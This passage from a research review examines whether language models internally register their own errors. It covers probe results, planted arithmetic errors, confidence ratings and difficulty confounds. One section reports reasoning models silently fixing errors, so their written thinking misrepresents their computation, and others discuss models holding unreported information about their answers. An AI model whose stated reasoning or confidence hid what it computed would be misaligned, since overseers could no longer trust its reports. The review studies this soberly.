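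The signal also seems tied to mathematics. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the probe trained on mathematics scored 0.54 for the 3B model and 0.55 for the 7B model. Probes trained on ARC scored 0.54 and 0.69, respectively, on new questions. If these models had a general error signal, the mathematics probe should have done better.

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67, which is above chance. A user would hardly take 4 out of 5 as a warning, but the rating contains some of the information that the model supposedly does not report.

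### Errors planted in earlier steps

Researchers who plant errors themselves know where each one is and can show the model the same problem with and without it. Goel and colleagues generated 500 arithmetic problems from 12 templates and corrupted an intermediate result in the model's earlier turn in one of five ways. If the correct step was 12 × 8 = 96, for instance, the corrupted step might give 97 (off by one), 20 (adding instead of multiplying) or 960 (a misplaced decimal point). The other two errors used the wrong unit, such as hours for minutes, or swapped a percentage for its complement, such as 70% for 30%.

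Probes on the last token of the prompt distinguished corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.985 to 0.994 across the five models and settings. The best measure of uncertainty in the models' output reached only 0.57 to 0.69. The researchers then trained probes on four kinds of error and tested them on the fifth. Wrong units and misplaced decimal points gave perfect scores in every model. Off-by-one errors were the hardest to detect, but their lowest score was still 0.916. Of the detection results, this one best supports the idea that different errors leave a common trace.

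The models replied without hedging and gave no sign that they had noticed an error. When the researchers asked for confidence scores, the models mostly gave one of two extreme scores, and their answers were wrong about equally often at each.

A supplementary result makes the detection less impressive. When Goel and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, a probe on Qwen2.5-3B already reached about 0.91 at layer 0, the network's input, where each token's hidden state depends only on which token it is. An average over that layer captures little more than how often each token appears in the prompt, so the probe could detect most corrupted chains before the model had computed anything. The templates draw their quantities from fixed sets of values, so wrong results may stand out as numbers that clean chains rarely contain.

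The main probes don't have this problem in the same form. They read only the last token, which carried no information at layer 0 (AUROC 0.500), so they depended on something the model had computed. But about 0.4 of the rise came in the first layer, which suggests that the model had picked up on unusual tokens rather than checked the arithmetic.

Planted errors may also be easier for a model to detect than its own. If a model computes 97 when the answer is 96, whatever caused the mistake may lead it to accept 97 when it reads the number back. It is less likely to accept a planted 97, because it might well have computed 96 on its own.

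The silence is also less striking because Qwen3-4B's replies in its standard mode averaged 18 tokens, which leaves little room for comment. With extended reasoning switched on, its replies averaged 90 tokens, and 1.9% of them included hedging.

The probes did not predict which corrupted chains would end in a wrong answer, which is a problem for this view. If the model noticed the planted error, one might expect it to recover more often when the signal was stronger. Goel and colleagues point out that nearly every corrupted chain may produce a very high score, in which case the scores cannot rank the chains by outcome. The models also solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems. Since a chain counted as a failure only if the model had solved the clean version, there were relatively few failures to predict.

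### The right result behind a wrong output

Researchers can also probe for the correct answer itself. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model, sums such as "327+471=". They saved the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so they focused on the hundreds digit, which accounted for most of the errors. They assembled 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong, and trained one set of probes to predict the digit the model would write and another to predict the correct digit.

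In the later layers, the hidden states for different digits lay roughly around a circle. One probe projected each hidden state onto a plane and converted its angle θ into a digit, 10θ/2π, so that half a turn gives 5. A probe that placed the digits along a straight line did badly. The circular probe and two more flexible ones exceeded 90% accuracy for both the model's digit and the correct one. Since the model got about half the sums wrong, the probes must have found the correct digit in roughly 80% or more of the sums it got wrong, far more than guessing would achieve.

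Sun and colleagues then predicted an error whenever the two probes disagreed. This rule and similar detectors were right more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves. They trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two numbers being added, and these were 88% to 100% accurate. If the answer probes could add, they should have succeeded at layer 5 too, but they succeeded only at much later layers. The researchers conclude that the model had built up "partial, noisy information" about the result rather than a clean representation of the correct answer.

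That caution matters for the claim that models notice their errors. At the equals sign, the model hasn't yet made the error. Suppose the sum is 605 and the hidden state lies near the boundary between 5 and 6 for the first digit. The model may write 5 while a trained probe, which has learned a slightly better boundary, outputs 6. Both answers would then come from a single imprecise estimate, and the model need not have compared the right answer with the wrong one, as the researchers did.

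The signal carried over to another setting. Sun and colleagues took word problems that need only addition from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and had the model write each step as an equation. Without further training, detectors trained on bare sums correctly classified about 85% of these steps. This is much better than the transfer from mathematics to science questions, but the operation and format were almost the same as in the bare sums.

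Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tried to extract the solution by transplanting hidden states. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B solve GSM8K problems step by step. Then they asked for an immediate answer to the same question, without reasoning, and replaced the hidden state at the end of that prompt with one from the earlier solution. Without a transplant, only 8.7% of Llama's immediate answers were correct. At least one transplant led to the right answer for 99.5% of the questions, including nearly all those where the original reasoning had failed.

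Requiring only "at least one" success makes this a generous test, because a 150-token solution transplanted from 16 layers gives the model 2,400 chances. Successful transplants were much sparser when the original reasoning was wrong. Many of them also made the model write out its reasoning again, so some may have worked by prompting a second attempt that happened to succeed. Random vectors of the same size reproduced 20.7% of the successes, so the content of the transplanted states usually mattered. But that content could have been useful information about how to start the problem, without any sign that the first attempt had gone wrong. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that the earliest tokens were the most successful sources, which fits that explanation.

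### Errors that disappear without comment

If a model corrects an error without mentioning it, its processing must have responded to the error. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports this behaviour in reasoning models, which write a long passage of "thinking" before their final answer. The researchers planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the thinking and let the model continue. In one case the thinking carried the error through to a conclusion of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

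In GSM8K tests with planted errors, three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 ended their thinking with a wrong result but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B made open corrections more often, in 43% of cases, and recovered silently in 20%.

These results come closer than any probe result to showing that a model registers errors, because the planted error changed what the model did next. The main alternative is that the model solved the problem again when it wrote the final answer, without registering a mistake. Phan and colleagues tried to exclude this by hiding the original question, and separately by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Silent recovery persisted in both tests. It also persisted on new, unpublished problems, so memorised answers do not explain it. But a model that cannot see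 the question can still add the 3 and the 4 in a line that reads 3 + 4 = 6, and a fixed opening phrase does not prevent it from recalculating.

Silent recovery was rare when the models made their own errors. It occurred on 1.9% of ordinary GSM8K problems for the 8B model and on 0.5% or fewer for the others, partly because the models seldom reasoned wrongly. When their thinking did reach a wrong result, they recovered silently in about 5% to 11% of cases, still far below the rate for planted errors. A planted slip in simple addition is one the model would seldom make itself, so it can easily redo the sum correctly, whereas its own errors often reflect something it cannot do.

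*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a wider search for reasoning in which a model made an error and silently fixed it later. The search found only cases in which the model had probably seen the problem in training. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists silent correction among the ways written reasoning can misrepresent a model's computation, but links it to memorised knowledge. A model that remembers the answer can write it down whether or not it has detected a flaw in the earlier steps.

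### How much the output already gives away

A model's output includes the probability of each token as well as the words, so an error signal is hidden only to the extent that it is missing from both. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured how much of a probe's signal remains after controlling for output confidence, counting poor predictions of the next token in ordinary text as errors. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the correlation between the probe's scores and the size of the prediction error was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 after controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the overall size of the hidden state. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, so most of what the probes detected was ordinary output confidence.

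The remainder is the part that could support the view. Carmichael trained a small neural network on GPT-2's final layer to predict the same errors. After Carmichael also controlled for that network's predictions, a signal from a middle layer still correlated with the errors at 0.140. GPT-2 had apparently computed something relevant to its errors that the small network could not recover from the final layer.

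Not every model has such a remainder. It was strong in Llama-3.2-1B (0.286) but close to noise in Llama-3.2-3B (0.091) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.093). Training can also remove it. Carmichael followed two models from Pythia, a family used to study training, and the signal appeared early in both. It later faded in the 1.4B model but persisted in the 1B model, although the 1.4B model became the better predictor.

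Carmichael also measured how many errors a probe catches that output confidence misses, using three models on three question-answering tasks. Each method flagged the 20% of cases it rated most suspect. In seven of the nine combinations, errors that only the probe caught made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors. Flagging cases at random could give a similar result. If confidence catches 40% of the errors, randomly flagging a fifth of the cases will catch about a fifth of the remaining 60%, or 12% of the total. Carmichael computed a random baseline only for ordinary text, where GPT-2's probe beat it by 1.9 percentage points at the same 20% setting. On fluent false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, the probe performed close to chance.

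An outside observer can use more than token probabilities to detect errors. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a stronger baseline from the prompt, the text and format of the answer, token probabilities, stated confidence and the agreement among repeated answers, then measured how much hidden states improved on it. On a task of recalling cybersecurity identifiers, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004, but the baseline was already nearly perfect because fabricated identifiers are easy to recognise. On multiple-choice questions, where there was more room for improvement, hidden states added 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.026 to 0.052.

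The gain is much smaller than the gap between the probe and stated confidence in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, though the two experiments used different tasks. Li and colleagues' baseline also had advantages that an ordinary user lacks, including repeated answers and more than a thousand labelled examples. A user who reads a single confident reply does not see the probabilities behind it. Still, on Li and colleagues' tasks, most of the information that would have warned the user was available outside the hidden states.

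## The case that models evaluate their answers and report only part of the result

Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that a language model assesses each answer after writing it, and that its stated confidence and yes/no verdicts express only part of this assessment. This claim is more limited than saying that models know their errors and don't report them. The assessment can itself be wrong, so a model may endorse an error because it misjudged the answer. The researchers' framework comes from studies of how people judge their own decisions.

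### First-order and second-order confidence

In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) consider someone who has to say whether something is moving left or right. The true direction, d, is −1 for left and 1 for right. The person has noisy internal evidence, X_act, with mean d and standard deviation σ, and answers "right" whenever X_act is above 0. Confidence is the probability that this answer is correct.

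In a first-order system, the same evidence determines both the answer and the confidence. If the two directions are equally likely and σ is 1, then:

P(right | X_act) = 1/(1 + e^(−2X_act))

Evidence of 0.3 makes the person answer "right" with a confidence of 0.65, and evidence of −0.3 makes them answer "left" with the same confidence. Evidence favouring the other direction would have produced the other answer, so confidence never falls below 0.5. The person can be unsure but can never conclude that they made an error.

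Evidence that arrives after the decision removes this limit. Suppose the person answers "right" on evidence of 0.3 and then receives a second, independent sample of −1. The total is −0.7, and the probability that "right" was correct drops to 0.20. Fleming and Daw call this a post-decisional model. Yeung and Summerfield (2012) conclude in *Metacognition in human decision-making* that human confidence and error detection both depend on processing after the decision.

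In a second-order system, confidence depends on separate evidence, X_conf, that is related but not identical to X_act. The person combines X_conf with the answer they gave and infers how likely that answer is to be right, much as they would judge someone else's answer. They detect errors best when X_conf is precise and only loosely correlated with X_act. Because the answer also counts as evidence, confidence was about 0.7 in one of Fleming and Daw's simulations even when X_conf favoured neither direction, since the simulated person's answers were usually right.

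Kumaran and colleagues treat a language model's token probabilities as its first-order signal, since under greedy decoding they always favour the answer it gave. This argument holds less strictly for open questions than for choices between two answers. If the most probable of many possible answers has a probability of 0.2, a first-order system could still rate that answer as probably wrong, even without a better one to offer. The researchers therefore need to show that a model's judgement of its answer contains information that its token probabilities do not.

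They compare the two signals to recall and recognition. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" and realise on hearing it that it is wrong. Producing a name requires recall and judging it requires recognition, which rely on partly separate processes. Similarly, a model has to retrieve its answer from the question alone, but once the answer is in the text, later hidden states can reflect whether the whole answer fits the question.

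### A rating stored before anyone asks for it

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied when a model forms the confidence it states. Their prompt gave Gemma 3 27B a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a line break, a list of ten confidence labels and "Confidence:". The model might work out its rating at that last colon, when it has to produce one, or form it at the line break and retrieve it later. The hidden state at the line break cannot reflect the request for a rating, because the request comes later in the prompt.

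The evidence favours the line break. Probes could predict the rating from earlier layers there than at the colon. When the researchers altered the hidden state at the line break, the rating changed, but the same alteration one token later had no effect. They also probed the last token before the answer, where the model computes the probabilities for the answer's first token. That probe explained about 20% of the variation in the ratings, far less than a probe at the line break.

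People also judge their answers better once they have given them. In an anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw cite, participants' confidence ratings separated right from wrong decisions better when given after the decision than before it, as the second-order model predicts. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. In most layers, probes on hidden states from after the solution had a lower calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) than probes on states from before it.

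Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues then tested whether the rating reflects only the token probabilities. They summarised the probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together these explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence. Adding the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%, so the rating contains much information that the token probabilities lack.

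That extra content did not make the rating more accurate than the average log-probability, though the rating may be largely independent of it. The average log-probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

The researchers also found evidence of a stored rating in Qwen 2.5 7B, in Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral. In Magistral, information about the rating increased during the written reasoning and peaked at the last token of that reasoning, so the assessment seems to begin before the final answer. The researchers did not test whether small changes of wording, or an instruction to respond confidently, would alter the stored rating or only how the model expressed it.

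### Answering, checking and answering again

In their next experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question and rated its confidence. It then saw the question and its answer again and judged whether the answer was correct, replying "Y" or "N". Finally, it saw its verdict and gave a second answer. The first answers were usually one to three tokens long and contained no reasoning that the model could later check for mistakes. The model used greedy decoding, so a second answer could not improve through random sampling.

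Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The d′ and c quoted earlier for Gemma's checks come from the rates at which it endorsed its right answers (98%) and its wrong ones (68%):

z(0.98) ≈ 2.05 and z(0.68) ≈ 0.47

d′ ≈ 2.05 − 0.47 ≈ 1.6

c ≈ −½(2.05 + 0.47) ≈ −1.3

These values are slightly smaller in magnitude than the paper's 1.67 and −1.34 because z rises steeply near 1, so rounding a rate there by half a percentage point affects the result. In the paper's counts, the model rejected 540 of 1,764 wrong answers and so endorsed 69.4%. Using that rate with a hit rate of 98.5% gives almost exactly the published values.

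About 85% of the answers that Gemma rejected by answering "N" were wrong. Among wrong answers, token log-probability predicted whether Gemma rejected them no better than guessing, while stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the method.

The check also seems to add information about whether an answer is correct. Its d′ corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88, again assuming two normal curves of equal width, compared with 0.76 for log-probability and 0.74 for stated confidence on the same questions. The 0.88 is uncertain because it is extrapolated from a judge that almost never rejected a right answer, but it is the best sign in these data that checking an answer gives the model information it lacked when writing it.

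### Why the model so seldom answers "No"

Some leaning towards "Yes" is sensible for a model that is right three times out of four. For a judge who wants to be correct as often as possible, the best criterion under the same assumption is:

c = ln(P(wrong)/P(right))/d′ = ln(0.245/0.755)/1.67 ≈ −0.67

Such a judge would endorse about 44% of the wrong answers. Gemma's criterion was twice as far towards "Yes" as this judge's, so Gemma's overall accuracy explains only about half of its bias.

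Models also favour answers because they gave them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in identical answers from a user. Across six open models, confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer was the model's own. Because the answers were identical, their content cannot explain the difference. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that choosing an answer raises a model's confidence in it and makes the model stick to it despite contrary evidence.

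Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma check wrong answers that another model, GPT-4o, had written for 1,929 of the questions. They labeled each one "the candidate's answer" in the prompt.

| Wrong answer | Endorsed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Plausible alternative | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

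The model confirmed at least 97% of right answers throughout, so the shift in c does not necessarily mean that it stopped leaning towards "Yes". The criterion, c, measures how far the model's threshold for saying "Yes" lies from the midpoint between right and wrong answers. When wrong answers become easier to spot, that midpoint moves away from the right answers, and c approaches zero even if the threshold stays where it was. So the model may apply much the same standard to every answer, and endorse more of its own errors because they are the answers it found most plausible and therefore look more like right answers to it.

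### What the probe predicts

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the line break after the answer, before the model was instructed to check it. They compared each probe with the best prediction from the model's behaviour, using log-probability, stated confidence and, where relevant, the correctness of the first answer or the strength of the verdict. The table gives the AUROC for each.

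| What is predicted | Gemma 3 27B: behaviour | Gemma 3 27B: probe | Qwen 2.5 7B: behaviour | Qwen 2.5 7B: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Y" or "N", all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 | 0.860 | 0.961 |
| "Y" or "N", wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 | 0.646 | 0.917 |
| Success of the second attempt, wrong answers that the model changed | 0.475 | 0.614 | 0.575 | 0.679 |

The figures in the first two rows measure how well the probe predicts the verdict the model will output when asked about an error, not how well the probe detects errors. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict (the log-probability of "Y" minus that of "N"), but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

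When a model endorses its own error, this probe therefore tends to classify the error as correct too, based on the model's internal state. The model's evaluation is largely settled by the line break and is favourable for most of its errors. When it is unfavourable, the model usually reports the error if asked, but not before.

The comparison also favors the probe, which reads a hidden state from the same run as the verdict, a few words before the model gives that verdict. The stated confidence comes from a separate run, and in the earlier experiments, Gemma's ratings of the same answers in two separate runs correlated at only 0.63. Some of the probe's lead over stated confidence may reflect inconsistency between runs rather than information the model left out of its rating.

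Among wrong answers, the probe's score was almost uncorrelated with log-probability (0.02). A post-decisional system, which adds new evidence to the old, should show some correlation; in the left-or-right example, it would be about 0.4 among errors. The result therefore favours a model in which confidence comes from a separate assessment, although token probabilities are only a rough measure of the evidence behind an answer.

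### How much of the unreported part concerns truth

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* tests more directly what a model leaves out. Gemma 4 31B answered 2,000 four-option factual questions and later had to either commit to each answer or replace it with "I don't know". A probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, about 0.12 higher than log-probability and two kinds of stated confidence combined. A probe trained to predict correctness reached only 0.66, about the same as those measures combined achieved on that task. On these questions, the hidden state contained unreported information about whether the model would commit to its answer, but apparently none about whether the answer was right.

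The paper also removed the part of stated confidence that log-probability could explain. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the remainder still predicted which answers the model would withdraw (median AUROC 0.64) but not which were correct (0.49). This is a problem for the second-order view, which holds that the part of confidence independent of log-probability detects errors.

The question format might explain why the check did better on trivia. On a multiple-choice question, a model sees all the options before it chooses, so its first answer already relies on recognition and a later check adds less. With an open question, the model has to recall an answer before it can recognise it as wrong. Nobody has compared the two formats on the same questions in these experiments.

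Other studies find that hidden states do contain more information about correctness than models' stated confidence does. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe beat the stated confidence of a Qwen model and a Ministral model on every measure. Qwen's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.661 on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Good calibration is fairly easy for a probe, because it learns from the labels how often the model is right, but this probe was also better than stated confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Beating stated confidence doesn't by itself show how much of the probe's information was already in the token probabilities.

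Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models answer each question 50 times, then trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the true share. They also trained a probe to predict stated confidence and found that the two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). They conclude that the model has the information it needs to rate itself accurately but doesn't use it.

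Perpendicular weights are weaker evidence of separate signals than they seem. The numbers in a hidden state tend to vary together, so two probes can use quite different weights and still give similar scores. Miao and Ungar also took their hidden states from the last token before the answer, so their probe could reflect how likely the model was to answer correctly but could not assess the answer itself.

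### Residual doubt and errors the model can fix

The best evidence that a model's verdict reports only part of its evaluation comes from the second attempts in the trivia experiment. After endorsing a wrong answer, Gemma changed it 27% of the time when asked for the correct answer. Being asked again might lead a model to change any answer, but Qwen, for which the paper gives both rates, changed 17.3% of the wrong answers it had endorsed with a "Y" and only 0.7% of the right ones.

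The probe predicted which of the wrong answers Gemma had endorsed it would later change, with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with only 0.556 for the model's behaviour. Gemma had given the same verdict on all of these answers, so the probe was clearly using information the model had not reported. That information may have been an assessment that an answer was acceptable but less secure than others, rather than a suppressed judgement that it was wrong. Gemma's second replies also often included some reasoning, which could have led it to a new answer.

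Predicting whether a change would succeed was much harder. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right, whether it had endorsed or rejected the first one. Stated confidence and the strength of the verdict predicted success no better than chance. The probe did a little better, with an AUROC of 0.614. With this many cases the standard error is about 0.02, so the effect is small but probably real.

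Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains information about whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. Their replication on a second task gave a much stronger result. Gemma labelled pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the researchers analysed the 3,395 pairs it labelled "neutral". Gemma was poor at checking these labels (d′ = 0.53) and showed no bias towards answering "Yes". But when it changed a wrong label, the probe predicted whether the new label was correct with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.512 for predictions from its behaviour.

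The two results may not reflect the same signal. Probes trained to predict successful changes on one task did little or no better than guessing on the other (0.547 and 0.477). Probes for the verdict itself transferred better, reaching 0.934 from the sentence pairs to trivia but only 0.587 from trivia to the sentence pairs.

A probe could also predict successful changes by detecting how well the model knows the subject. A model's second try is more likely to succeed on a question it answers correctly in 8 of 20 attempts than on one it never answers correctly. To control for this, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma answer each trivia question 20 times and added the share of correct answers to their behavioural predictors. The probe still improved the prediction of whether the second answer would be right, from 0.915 to 0.934. But the same kind of predictors had scored only 0.475 on the 856 changed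 answers, so this test must have included many easier cases, such as right answers that the model kept. The result does not show that the probe's small advantage on the changed answers would remain after the same control.

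## The case that probes read the difficulty of the question

How well a model knows a subject could explain the success of probes as well as the success of its second attempts. A probe can predict errors by detecting that a question is hard, obscure or of a kind the model usually gets wrong, without any information about the answer the model gave.

Hidden states contain information about difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes linear probes trained to predict human difficulty ratings. The rank correlation between the predictions and the ratings reached 0.88 for problems from American mathematics competitions and 0.81 for problems from programming contests.

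*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes how hard a question is for humans from a model's expected success rate, the share of its attempts at the question that would succeed. A correctness probe could use either, but the success rate would help it more. If a model's hidden states reflected its success rate, that self-knowledge would be useful, because the model could ask for help with questions it usually fails. But the rate is the same for right and wrong attempts at a question, so the model couldn't use it to detect that a particular attempt had gone wrong.

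### Why a high AUROC does not settle the matter

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Yigit Utku Bulut shows how an AUROC can hide the difference. An AUROC is an average over pairs of one right and one wrong attempt. In some pairs both attempts are at the same question, and in the others they are at different questions. If λ is the share of same-question pairs, the average splits into two parts:

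pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Take the earlier example of a score that only identifies the question, this time with ten attempts at each. The model solves question A nine times and question B once, and the score gives every attempt at A the value 0.9 and every attempt at B the value 0.1. The ten right and ten wrong attempts make 100 pairs:

| Right attempt | Wrong attempt | Number of pairs | Total credit |
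|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| B | B | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| A | B | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| B | A | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The score gets 90 of 100 points, which is an AUROC of 0.90. In the formula, λ is 0.18, the within-question AUROC is 0.5, and the between-question AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.988, so the AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 ≈ 0.90.

λ shrinks as the number of questions grows. Yuan and colleagues collected only one attempt per question for their headline AUROC of 0.95, so λ is zero and the whole figure comes from comparisons between questions. A probe that detects errors could produce that figure, but so could one that detects how difficult the question is.

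Collecting several attempts per question helps little if researchers still pool them. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) applies the same decomposition to measures of how certain a model is of its tokens. On average, 99.05% of the pairs matched attempts at different questions. One measure, the logit gap, had an AUROC of 0.801 between questions, 0.583 within them and 0.799 when pooled. With so few same-question pairs, going from guessing to perfect discrimination within questions would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.005. The AUROC was higher between questions than within them in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure, though in 13 the difference could have been due to chance.

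### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut estimated how well difficulty alone can predict errors, using 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for 91,573 problems. The predictor for each solution was the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. It used neither the solution nor the wording of the question. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the prediction was that both attempts would have the same outcome. The AUROC was 0.873, compared with published values of 0.79 to 0.95 for probes on hidden states. On a set of hard science questions with 256 attempts each, the same method reached 0.917.

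This shows that a score in the published range is no evidence of anything beyond difficulty. Bulut's predictor used the graded results of other attempts, which a probe does not have, so the result doesn't establish that the published probes detect difficulty.

Bulut then tested Joey David's 2025 report that hidden states from the first four tokens of a solution predict its success with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut rebuilt the experiment with public data, in which a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. Pooled across problems, the AUROC after four tokens was 0.849. When Bulut applied the same probe within each of the 22 problems where the model had succeeded and failed often enough to compare the two, the AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed near chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512.

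The pooled AUROC also fell quickly, to 0.586 by token 16 and about 0.55 from token 32 onward. Bulut's explanation is that the early hidden states still reflect the question, whose influence fades as the model writes.

A probe trained on pooled data might miss a weak signal within questions, because differences between questions dominate its training. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained a new probe on what remained. It was no better than guessing at token 4 and reached an AUROC of only 0.556 at token 32. Separate probes for each problem worked well on just three of the 22, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at token 4. In two of those three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, so the probes had probably detected that the model was about to answer without working through the problem.

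These results undermine claims that a model "knows" from its first few words that it will fail. They bear much less on probes of finished solutions. Four tokens into a solution, there is usually no error to register. The question's influence also fades as the solution goes on, so its difficulty is a poorer explanation for what a probe finds hundreds of tokens later. But a finished solution can reflect difficulty in other ways, such as its length.

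Bulut also ran a preregistered test on held-out data. A baseline predicted success from the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic and simple features of the question's wording. Adding fifteen summaries of the model's behaviour over its first 512 tokens, including its uncertainty and the movement of its hidden states, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test could have missed a substantial effect. It covered only 33 attempts at 17 problems by two small models, and the baseline was already perfect for one of them.

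### Whether a model's own hidden states have an advantage

If probes detect a difficulty that is similar for every model, a model's errors should be about as predictable from another model's hidden states as from its own. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each question to all three models and saved the hidden states at the question's last token. To predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Qwen's hidden states and others on Llama's and Gemma's.

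On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states did not consistently predict its success better than other models' hidden states did. Gemma's were somewhat better at predicting Gemma's success on factual questions. But they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models' success, so they may simply represent questions in more useful detail. On mathematics, no model's own hidden states had an advantage.

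Ashuach and colleagues suspected that a model's own hidden states predict its success better than another model's do, but that agreement between the models was hiding this advantage. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that detects whether Llama will succeed is usually right about Qwen too. The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own hidden states now gave better predictions than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On mathematics, they still gave no advantage.

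The researchers put the factual advantage at about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the model's own probe closes:

(own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC)

In a version of the test that added a larger Qwen model as another source, the three original models' own probes beat the best other model's probe by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC. The largest difference was for Gemma on trivia. It closed 6.8% of the gap, which implies that the best other model's probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. These figures are averages over layers, and using each probe's best layer instead gives differences of 0.03 to 0.08.

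The result would still suggest that models represent something about their own knowledge even if questions on which models disagree are unfair to the other model's probe. A probe that detects from Llama's hidden states that Llama will succeed, and predicts the same for Qwen, is bound to be wrong on these questions. But this handicap exists only if Llama's hidden states contain information specific to Llama's chances. The advantage of a model's own probe was absent in early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it comes from the model's attempt to recall the fact.

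When the researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes on the model's hidden states kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing on the factual datasets. Much of what these probes detect is apparently how familiar the model is with the people and things in a question.

All these probes use only the question, before the model has written an answer. They can show whether a model represents its chances of answering correctly, but not whether it detects an error after making one. Kumaran and colleagues found that much of a model's assessment of an answer forms only after it has written the answer, so probes applied at that point may show a larger advantage than the small one here.

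*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned whole language models to predict correctness on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions on many subjects. Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's with 78.2%. But Llama got 78.3% of MMLU right, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would have done just as well. When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the right answers.

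In a more informative experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models and had it judge answers from the text alone. Its AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's answers was 0.890, compared with 0.857 when it was trained on Llama's record alone and 0.807 for Llama's own P(True). A separate model trained on many models' records could therefore judge Llama's answers better than Llama did when asked. Llama's hidden states may still contain more information than Llama reported, but good error prediction does not require access to them.

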